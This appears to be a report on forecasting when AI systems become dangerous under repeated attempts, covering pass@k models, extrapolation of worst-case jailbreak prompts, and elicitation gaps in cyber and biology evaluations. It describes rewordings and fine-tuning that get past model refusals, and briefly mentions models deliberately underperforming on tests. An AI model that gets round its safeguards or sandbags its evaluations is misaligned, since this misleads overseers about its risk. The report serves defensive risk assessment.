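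Feng and colleagues also found that a ranking based on one attempt can reverse with more attempts. They compared two ways of making the requests to GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. A forecaster who compares two systems by their average success rates per attempt could therefore be wrong about which will cross the danger threshold first.

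When α is small, success grows slowly with more attempts because there is a long tail of hard tasks. The paper says that success grows quickly in this case, which contradicts its own formula. If half the requests are unsolved after 100 attempts, reducing that share to 5% takes 1,000 attempts in total with α = 1, but about 215,000 with α = 0.3.

### More tasks or more attempts per task

Both tests show that the beta model can predict well, but not that a small test can confirm the model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that if every task gets n attempts, the success counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across tasks. Different distributions of p can therefore fit the counts equally well but give different forecasts for k > n, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

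With one attempt per task, for example, even a million tasks could not distinguish a set where the model has a 1% chance of solving each task on any attempt from one where it always solves 1 task in 100 and never solves the rest. Two attempts per task would distinguish these two sets, but other pairs of sets would still look the same.

Singh and Singh measured this problem using data from Brown and colleagues. Llama 3 70B left 3.1% of mathematics problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Results from 16 attempts per problem would have been compatible with any figure from 0.003% to 7.6%, while 64 attempts would have narrowed the range to between 3.08% and 3.19%. These ranges assume enough tasks that chance does not affect the counts, so a real test with 100 tasks would leave more uncertainty.

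On two sets of mathematics results and one of programming tasks, the beta-binomial forecast of the unsolved share was 6% to 43% too high. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the forecast for 1,000 attempts was too low by a factor of at least 85. The model solved all but one of the 127 problems more than 20% of the time, but solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. The forecast failed because a smooth curve fitted to the easy problems did not account for one this hard.

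This result conflicts with some of the advice from Feng and colleagues. In their simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks gave the most precise estimate of α. That is good advice if p follows a beta distribution, but ten attempts per task provide very little evidence of whether it does near zero, which is the part that matters for a large N. A sensible compromise is to make a few dozen attempts at every task and use the rest on those still unsolved.

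### What breaks the forecast

The beta model implies that enough attempts will solve every task, so it fails when some tasks have p exactly zero. Llama 3 70B had no success in 10,000 attempts at 87 of the 140 programming tasks, which puts an upper bound of 0.03% on p for each. A million attempts would solve nearly all of these tasks if p is one in 100,000 on each, but none if p is zero.

Feng and colleagues allow for impossible tasks by assuming that a share π of tasks can never be solved. The forecast is then (1 − π) times the success that the beta model predicts for the rest. However, π is hard to estimate. Kazdan and colleagues simulated tasks of which half had p = 30% and half were impossible. When every task got the same number of attempts, the fit could not separate impossible tasks from hard ones and predicted too much success. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks brought the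 forecast close to the truth much sooner. False successes make the problem worse. If a scorer wrongly passes one attempt in 1,000, an impossible task looks like one with p = 0.1%, and the model will forecast a 95% chance of solving it within 3,000 attempts.

The forecast also assumes that each attempt starts fresh, but an actor who learns from failures can do much better. Suppose p, the chance of success on each attempt, starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points after each failure. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 45%, compared with 9.5% without learning. A fit to independent attempts cannot reveal this difference, so evaluators have to run separate tests of attackers who learn.

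The fitted α and β describe one set of tasks under one set of test conditions. If every p is a tenth as large for the real targets as for the test tasks, 1,000 attempts will solve about the same share of them as 100 attempts solved in the test. In the Beta(0.3, 30) example, 1,000 attempts would then solve 36% of the targets instead of 65.5%. Because the model describes an average over tasks, it is also a poor guide to the most dangerous prompt among many.

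Even with the right model and the right tasks, forecasters may have too few measured success rates near zero to estimate α well. If half the tasks are unsolved after 100 attempts, an α of 0.2 leaves 20% unsolved after 10,000, while an α of 0.4 leaves 8%. Forecasters can check the fit by, for example, fitting the model to the first 20 attempts per task and predicting the outcome at 100. Neither this check nor the published tests cover as many attempts as a large attacker could make. With 10,000 attempts per task, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below one in 10,000, and the results of a million attempts would depend largely on tasks with rates that low.

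## Forecasting the most dangerous prompt among many

Someone who can make many attempts can also send thousands of different prompts, some with a much higher p than others. The forecaster then needs to estimate the highest p among, say, 100,000 prompts when the evaluators could test only 1,000. The beta model estimates this maximum poorly. Jones and colleagues developed a method that uses only the highest success rates.

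### From ten prompts to the best in 100,000

The evaluators start with m prompts, drawn at random from the same source as the prompts that people will later send. They estimate p for each one, either by sampling many outputs or by computing the probability that the model gives to one chosen output. They then turn each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A p of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, and a p of 0.001 has a score of −1.93. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a line extended through the scores never predicts a probability above 100%.

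Next, the evaluators keep the ten highest scores and estimate for each its survival probability S, the share of all prompts that score higher. For the i-th highest of m prompts, S is about i/m. (The paper doesn't state the exact rule, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from one of its graphs that it was i/(m + 1).) Ordinary least squares then gives the line that best fits the ten points:

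ln S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set S to 1/n. Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, the line becomes −ln n = aψ + b, and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast probability is p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Jones and colleagues print ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which does not follow from the preceding line of their derivation. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct form.

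Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Between these two points, ψ rises by 0.288 and ln S falls by 2.303, so a is −8.0 and b is −22.4. For n = 100,000, the score is −1.36 and p is about 2%. With the misprinted sign, p would be 99%. The 2% result is easier to get with powers of ten. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 raises p from 10^−4 to 10^−3. This multiplies the exponent by three-quarters, as does every further factor of ten.

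| One prompt in | Exponent of ten | Score (ψ) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | −1.27 | −1.07 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | −0.53 | −0.21 | 29% |

### Why the highest scores might follow a line

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a century of records. The average of many independent draws tends towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of the distribution they come from, and a similar result holds for the highest draw. If the rescaled distribution of the highest draw converges as the number of draws grows, it converges to one of three families. Values with a hard upper limit usually lead to the Weibull family, and values where huge outliers are fairly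 common lead to the Fréchet family. The Gumbel family covers most cases in between, where the tail thins out roughly exponentially.

In the Gumbel case, each equal step up in score removes about the same fraction of the remaining prompts, which is what a straight line for ln S means. A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has the survival function

S = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

At high scores the inner exponential, ε, is small, so 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε. ln S is therefore close to −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a line in ψ with slope −1/β.

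Prompts are not guaranteed to behave this way. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Drawing more prompts and keeping the best is also a kind of search, so −ln p for the best prompt might fall in the same way. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but only the tests can justify relying on it.

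Even for scores in the Gumbel family, the plot can stay curved far into the tail. In a normal distribution, one draw in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 above it. A straight line through these two points, with rarity on a log scale, predicts 4.62 for one in 100,000, but the true value is 4.26.

### Three measures of the risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest p among n prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen level. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one success when someone tries each of n prompts once:

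1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the example, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts is 2.1%. The actual highest p depends on which prompts people happen to send. Even if the line were exactly right, that value would fall between about 1% and 7% in nine cases out of ten. For behaviour frequency, the forecaster picks a level of p and reads off how rare prompts above it are. About one prompt in 6.6 million would have a p above 10%.

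Aggregate risk can be high even when every prompt is weak. Among 100,000 prompts, the top 1%, or about 1,000, would together have about a 42% chance of at least one success, although the best of them works only one time in 50. Aggregate risk suits cases where many people each try something once. Worst-query risk suits an actor who already knows the best prompt, since 50 attempts with it would succeed at least once 65% of the time. That prompt is hard to find because a single failure is almost as likely from a prompt that works 2% of the time as from one that never works.

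### How the forecasts did

In the main tests, a model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions on dangerous subjects. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions. They compared their line with a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores and so extrapolates from ordinary prompts. The table gives the average error in powers of ten and as the equivalent factor.

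| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50-fold) | 2.4 (250-fold) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6-fold) | 3.7 (4,500-fold) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (20-fold) | 2.5 (330-fold) |

The line put worst-query risk within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line's errors were mostly on the cautious side, with the risk underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. The line's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

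The tests of worst-query risk and aggregate risk measured the probability of one fixed sentence. The tests of behaviour frequency measured the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. Computing either probability takes only one pass through the model. But a harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one sentence understates the chance of getting such an answer. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 outputs per prompt and counted every output that contained the key word anywhere. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 when they used the highest rate in the test sample as the forecast. When the highest rate was below 50% in the sample but above it in the larger set, the line predicted the change 75% of the time. This is the most relevant result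 for a forecaster, though the larger set had at most 10,000 prompts and a key word does not prove that an answer is correct.

The line's advantage over the log-normal fit also depends on what evaluators measure. One test measured whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) led a model to choose power-seeking answers. The line's errors were about half those of the log-normal fit on single questions, but the two methods did about equally well on scores that combined ten questions.

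### Few data points and missing kinds of prompt

The ten highest scores in a sample cover only one factor of ten in rarity. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, they run from about one in 100 to one in 1,000, and a forecast for 100,000 prompts extends the fitted line by twice its length. Small differences in the top scores can therefore change the forecast a lot. If the top prompt in 1,000 had a p of 0.0005 in the example instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 would drop from 2% to 0.6%. With a p of 0.003, it would be 10%. Chance could easily produce either value, since the highest p would fall between about 0.0004 and 0.0085 in nine out of ten samples of 1,000 prompts. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but leaves much of it.

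Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast's errors to noise, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of prompt missing from the test sample. Noise usually makes the forecast somewhat too high, because the standard rule for S treats the top prompt as more common than it typically is. This agrees with the slight overestimates Jones and colleagues report. Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low. A missing kind of prompt makes it too low, possibly far too low. If one prompt in 100 million reliably gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real ones will include about 100.

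Real prompts seem to have this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would open with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose that case to illustrate a large error, but they were extrapolating by only a factor of eight. Anthropic's errors may have been cautious instead because of its prompts. For each question, one model wrote nearly all of them from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than prompts typed by thousands of strangers.

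People also adapt their prompts, but the method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum broke this assumption in a game where prompts are meant to extract a password from a model. The squared error more than quadrupled when the test sample contained only the mildest type of attack. Adapting a prompt doesn't always take much skill. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 plain rewordings of each of several hundred harmful requests. They tested 100 of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 attempts at each. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the rewording with the highest estimated risk.

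None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, because that extends it only a little on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million, when it was fitted over a factor of ten. The 29% in the example comes from extending the line that far, and no experiment has checked a figure of that kind. The number of prompts also keeps growing with worldwide use, so forecasters will want to extrapolate further each year.

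### Alternatives to the line

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a model's most likely next token is one particular rare token when inputs are drawn at random from a given source. This problem is simpler, and they could check their estimates against the true probabilities. It is a form of behaviour frequency, because with no randomness in the output, each input either produces the token or doesn't. To find the true probabilities, they ran three tiny models about 4.3 billion times on each of eight input sources, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

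Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the search, gave the best estimates. The other approach was extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it into the tail. The better version of extrapolation came second, and a simple normal fit did barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Like the line, extrapolation has the advantage that it can work when nobody can find a single failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where finding an input for a given output is infeasible but the output's probability is easy to work out. They tested strings of independently drawn tokens as inputs and single tokens as outputs, so their results are little evidence about long answers or agents.

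Later work mostly improves the inputs to a forecast. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling can estimate how often a prompt produces any harmful answer, and a forecast can use this estimate in place of the fixed sentence. They also used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to forecast worst-query risk on the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. The method also used the observed success rates directly, so it could not forecast a p higher than any in the sample.

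Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They train it until the line predicts its worst cases, because no forecaster who sees only common prompts can do well if the model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. On the toxic prompts, the gentlest version of this training cut the squared error of forecasts for a small model by a factor of 3.2. Only a developer can do this, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

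### Refusals or ability

For a request that a model should refuse, p combines two things:

p = P(complies) × P(correct, if it complies)

If the model already knows the answer, the second term is close to 1 and the forecast measures how well the refusals hold. The main tests at Anthropic were largely of this kind. Such a forecast helps predict when anyone will first succeed, which depends on safeguards, but is little help in predicting which system will first have the ability. Evaluators can check whether refusals or ability limit the success rate by running the same prompts on a version of the model without refusal training. Refusals are the limit if that version succeeds on 60% of attempts while the public model's best prompt succeeds on 2%, whereas ability is the limit if both succeed once in 1,000 attempts.

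The method can forecast ability when the model tries on every attempt and the prompts differ in ways that affect its skill, such as the plan they suggest. It also needs a reliable check of success and at least ten prompts that have succeeded, because a measured rate of zero has no score. Running 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each on a hard agent task would cost $3.8 million at $3.81 per run, the cost of Irregular's cheaper challenge. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping unpromising prompts early, but a prompt with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails 20 times in a row 98% of the time, so a short first round can't pick out the best ones. The approach is more practical once the best prompts succeed in at least a few percent of attempts.

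The line also implies that, among enough prompts, one will work almost every time. That is plausible for refusals, where the right wording may get the model to share knowledge it already has. But wording can't give a model a skill it lacks unless the prompt contains part of the solution, which is why Jones and colleagues removed prompts that included the answer's key word. If no permitted prompt could raise p above 5%, the line in the example would pass 5% at about a million prompts, and every forecast for more prompts than that would be too high.

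## Allowing for better elicitation than the evaluators used

Besides careful wording, elicitation can include better tools, longer runs or further training, and these can raise p even on a task that evaluators found almost impossible. The elicitation gap is the difference between the success rate evaluators measured and the rate the same system would reach with better elicitation. A forecast that ignores this gap will usually put the crossing too late.

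Better elicitation changes p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while repetition only adds attempts at the same p. Raising p from 0.1% to 1% increases the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 9.5% to 63%, about the same as making 1,000 attempts at 0.1%. The two are interchangeable only if p is small and the actor can tolerate failed attempts. An attacker with a single chance at a guarded network gains nothing from repetition but still benefits from a higher p. A better tool may also raise p above zero on tasks where no number of repeated attempts would otherwise succeed.

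### Expressing the gap in log-odds

Going from 0.1% to 1% is a rise of 0.9 percentage points, or a tenfold increase. Neither description carries over to a task where p is already 30%, since adding 0.9 points would hardly matter and multiplying by ten would give 300%. Log-odds avoid both problems. The log-odds of p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

and the gap is the log-odds under better elicitation minus the log-odds that the evaluators measured. For 0.1% the log-odds are −6.91 and for 1% they are −4.60, so the gap is 2.31. The same gap would raise a p of 30% to 81%. When p is small, a gap of g multiplies it by about e^g, so a gap of 1.1 triples p and a gap of 2.3 makes it ten times as large.

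The gap may vary by task. A debugger may greatly improve a model's results on one kind of flaw but not help with another, so forecasters should measure the gap on tasks that resemble the dangerous one.

### Re-testing old models with better tools

A finished model can improve a good deal without retraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods such as tool use and better prompting, and estimated that most of them helped at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

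Later re-tests of security benchmarks found much higher success rates than the original evaluations. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites CyberSecEval 2, Meta's test of exploiting flaws in short pieces of code. The original success rates were 5% on buffer overflows and 24% on more advanced memory flaws. Google's Project Zero team raised them to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent. The second increase is 2.3 in log-odds. A forecaster can only record the first as very large, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

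The other example is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, raised the success rate from 40% to 92% in five weeks, a gap of 2.8 in log-odds. They attribute both figures to GPT-4o. But the 40% comes from a 2023 paper, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so a better model may account for part of the gain.

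Re-testing the same model is the most direct way to measure how much earlier evaluators missed, but the answer comes late. Today's evaluators start with better tools than evaluators had in 2023, so they should miss less, but newer models can also do more with extra tools and time.

### Longer runs

AISI has done the most detailed work on how token limits affect results in cyber tests. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular. To keep long runs going, AISI's software replaced older parts of the record with summaries. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more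 than older ones. These runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests outside cybersecurity, with ten runs per task, and compared success at the usual token limits with success at higher ones.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
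|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are partly due to limits that were already generous, but on HealthBench, even a limit over 600 times as high made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that point understate what they can do.

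A tight token limit can make a feasible task look impossible. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the institute's 32-step network attack until it had at least 30 million tokens. A thousand runs with a limit of 2.5 million would presumably all have failed, and the usual bound would have put p below 0.3%, even for the version of Mythos Preview that succeeded in six of ten longer runs. That bound would have been correct for short runs, but it would not have helped forecast the success of an attacker willing to pay for longer ones.

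AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about two hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated under the lower limit. However, the longest task in AISI's suite is 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

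The higher limit also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. The gap is therefore growing in this domain, and a margin measured on last year's models may be too small for next year's.

Longer runs mean fewer attempts for the same money. When p is small, the chance of success depends mostly on N × p, so doubling the cost of each run is worthwhile only if it more than doubles p. AISI and Irregular found that as the limit on each run rises, the expected cost per success first falls, then rises again because runs that will fail anyway go on for longer. An actor with a fixed budget would do best with a limit near the one that minimizes this cost, which may be well below the limit that gives the highest p.

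### What $36 of computing can add

The Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Those eight hours would cost less than $36. The agent used an open model with 32 billion parameters and solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 steps.

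The attacker could make more attempts, allow more steps per attempt, have the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, train the model on its own successes, or have it redesign the agent's workflow. The attacker could not get help from people or stronger models. Within the budget, the best method raised the score by more than 40%, to above 81%.

Much of that gain may come from repetition. For targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on their own computer, the researchers measured success with pass@k. If each attempt had a 58% chance of success on every task, two plain attempts would reach 82% without better elicitation. Tasks vary in difficulty, so in practice it would take more than two. Rewriting the prompt after each failure solved more tasks than the same number of plain attempts, which is better evidence of elicitation. Each rewrite needed only one extra call to the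 model.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs. After five passes through this data, the model did better on the test tasks at every number of attempts. After ten passes, its answers were less varied, and it did better on the practice tasks with a single attempt but worse with many. A change that raises the average p can therefore lower pass@k if p falls on the tasks the model rarely solves. Someone forecasting for an N of 1,000 should compare the two versions over as many attempts as possible.

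### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to stop it refusing requests and to improve its skills in biology and cyber attacks.

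On written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Much of this gain came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. The model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols after being trained to do so.

The cyber training, which used 264 practice puzzles, improved the model's performance on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. The model completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints. Two other methods, training on a stronger model's successes and having the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

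The original model mostly failed the cyber tasks because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, and general training had already worked on those weaknesses. It hadn't been refusing the tasks, and the browser rarely helped. Reading failed runs can therefore give a forecaster some idea of the gap that better elicitation could close. Refusals and missing tools are relatively easy to fix, while poor judgement over a long task is much harder. Capabilities could still exceed this worst case, since the researchers used simple scaffolds and had no examples of real, previously unknown flaws to train on.

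### Prize contests

Evaluators can also pay outsiders to find what they missed. In March 2025, Palisade ran a 48-hour contest with 20 puzzles and $7,500 in prizes. It chose the puzzles expecting its own agent to solve about half. That agent solved 14, while four of the seven AI agents solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to develop, and another took only 17. Because both solved nearly every puzzle, the contest can't show whether the extra development time would have helped on harder ones.

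Palisade's agents did less well in a second contest, which had 62 challenges of more varied kinds. Its three agents solved five, three and two, while the best agent in the contest solved 20. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which Palisade's software wasn't built to do. Petrov and Volkov knew this was the cause, but someone who saw only the scores could easily have attributed the low scores to the models.

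Contests are cheap and bring in ideas that one team wouldn't have, but they don't measure the gap for a particular model. Entrants choose their own models and tools, and the results don't show how many runs each solution took. The outcome also depends on who enters. Palisade invited nine companies that build offensive AI, and none accepted. A forecaster who wants to measure the gap should give every team the same model and require them to report all their runs.

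### Counting the same gain twice

Many published scores already reflect repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues list the number of attempts behind several of them, including 12 for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task within 12 attempts. Its chance of success on a single attempt, p, is then 0.43%, and its chance of success within 100 attempts is 35%. A forecaster who mistook the 5% for p would predict a 99.4% chance of success within 100 attempts.

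The same mistake can inflate the elicitation gap. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Palisade's study of InterCode-CTF, gives its agent designs names ending in "@5" or "@10", which appears to be the number of attempts per task. If the 92% success rate allowed five attempts and the earlier 40% allowed one, repetition alone could explain the whole improvement, since five independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, succeed at least once 92% of the time. Some tasks are harder than others, so better elicitation probably did contribute, but we can't tell how much from the two totals. To measure the gap, evaluators need to give the old and new set-ups the same number of attempts at the same tasks.

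A single long run can also include repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. An actor with no way to check answers shouldn't expect the larger gain.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that once an agent's software has summarised its history a few times, continuing the run improves results no faster than making independent attempts. But feedback within a run can produce results that repeated attempts don't. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a small test with 15 hard programming tasks, independent attempts levelled off at around 80%, while agents that could respond to feedback reached about 98% or more with 20,000 tokens. With only 1,000 tokens, independent attempts did better.

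McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. At the highest limits, the ten short runs raised success from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, the short runs did better only once the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. Below that, each run was too short to make much progress. The comparison did not include cyber tasks.

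A forecaster should take p and the cost per attempt from runs of the same length. If p comes from 50-million-token runs at $10 each, $1,000 buys 100 attempts. Combining that p with the $1 price of a shorter run would give 1,000 attempts and a forecast that is far too high.

Gains from different methods can also overlap. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the original time limit on TerminalBench and found that most of the difference between scaffolds was due to how quickly they worked. A forecaster who adds one gap for a better scaffold and another for longer runs may count much of the improvement twice. Testing the methods together and measuring one combined gap is safer.

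### Entering the gap in a forecast

The size of the elicitation gap is uncertain, so allowing for it with a fixed margin, such as tripling p, distorts the forecast. As an illustration, suppose the measured p is 0.1%, and the forecaster gives a 25% chance that there is no gap, a 50% chance that better elicitation triples the odds of success, and a 25% chance that it multiplies them by ten.

| Gap in log-odds | Weight | Success within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
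|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.3 | 25% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Weighted average | | 4.1% | 31% | 88% |

A fixed margin of three would give the figures in the middle row. That forecast is too low for 10 or 100 attempts because it leaves out the chance of a much larger gap, and too high for 1,000 attempts because it leaves out the chance of no gap.

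A full forecast also accounts for uncertainty in p. The forecaster draws a value of p from its distribution, converts it to log-odds, adds a gap drawn from the distribution of gaps, converts the sum back to a probability, and calculates the chance of success within N attempts. The forecast is the average of this chance over several thousand draws. The method works even after a test with no successes, when the measured rate of zero has no finite log-odds, because the values of p are drawn from a prior updated on the failures and are all above zero.

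The published gaps can guide the choice of distribution, but they are biased toward large ones because researchers are more likely to write up a jump from 24% to 76% than five weeks of work that produced no improvement. OpenAI's cyber training shows that the gap can be close to zero. Forecasters should put more weight on large gaps if the evaluators used a basic scaffold, a tight token limit or a model that often refused, and most of the weight on small gaps if the evaluators had already tried hard to improve the results.

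### How much elicitation is enough?

An inability safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, even with no safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could make this argument for cyber attacks. In its main example, the developer has to show that the system can't help a technical person without security skills perform at the level of a trained apprentice. Low scores on hacking puzzles count as evidence only if the developer also shows that its evaluators didn't under-elicit the system.

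Limited elicitation may be enough for unskilled attackers, but for the most capable ones, evaluators should use the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Citing METR's elicitation guidelines, Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to keep improving the set-up on practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Spurious failures come from the set-up rather than a lack of ability, as when software parses the model's commands incorrectly. Ideally, evaluators would stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large gain. They should also check public leaderboards for better agents and have independent reviewers check their report and transcripts.

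Some gaps will remain because attackers have reason to hide their best methods, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train on. A model might also deliberately underperform when tested. For hidden methods and private data, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the test's threshold conservatively, but this requires many more runs when success rates are low. To claim that p stays below 1% despite a possible gap of 2.3, evaluators would have to show that the measured p is below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 runs without a success instead of 300.

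Maximal elicitation could instead overstate what ordinary actors can achieve. Few criminals have OpenAI's training software or a million dollars for computing, and Wallace and colleagues note that preparing some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They also estimated, by extending a fitted curve, that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but the number would probably deter an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system.

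This is a good reason not to use one worst-case figure for every actor, but it doesn't justify assuming no gap for ordinary actors. The Princeton improvements cost less than $36, and one contest entrant matched the top score after 17 hours of work. When someone publishes a better scaffold or an open model with its refusals removed, people who couldn't have made it can still use it. A method that only experts have today may reach less skilled attackers within months. Forecasters should give each kind of actor a separate distribution for the gap, and produce forecasts at both low and high elicitation.

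## Estimating the lead of first success over reliable success

The lead time for a task is the time between when a system first has even odds of succeeding within N attempts and when a system succeeds reliably. A forecaster who has a trend in 50% success rates can subtract the lead time to find when the danger starts for actors who can retry. If a system has a verified success in 1,000 attempts, the forecaster can add the lead time to estimate when an attacker will need only one or two.

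### From log-odds to months

Log-odds, the scale used earlier for the elicitation gap, also suit this calculation. A 50% success rate has log-odds of zero. Even odds within N attempts require a per-attempt success rate of p_N = 1 − 0.5^(1/N). If the log-odds rise by s a month, the lead is

lead = ln((1 − p_N) / p_N) / s

When N is 10 or more, the lead is approximately (ln N + 0.37) / s. The table uses s = 0.5, which means the odds of success grow by a factor of about 1.65 every month.

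| Attempts (N) | Success rate needed (p_N) | Log-odds | Lead over 50% reliability | Lead over 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | −2.6 | 5.3 months | 8.0 months |
| 100 | 0.69% | −5.0 | 9.9 months | 12.7 months |
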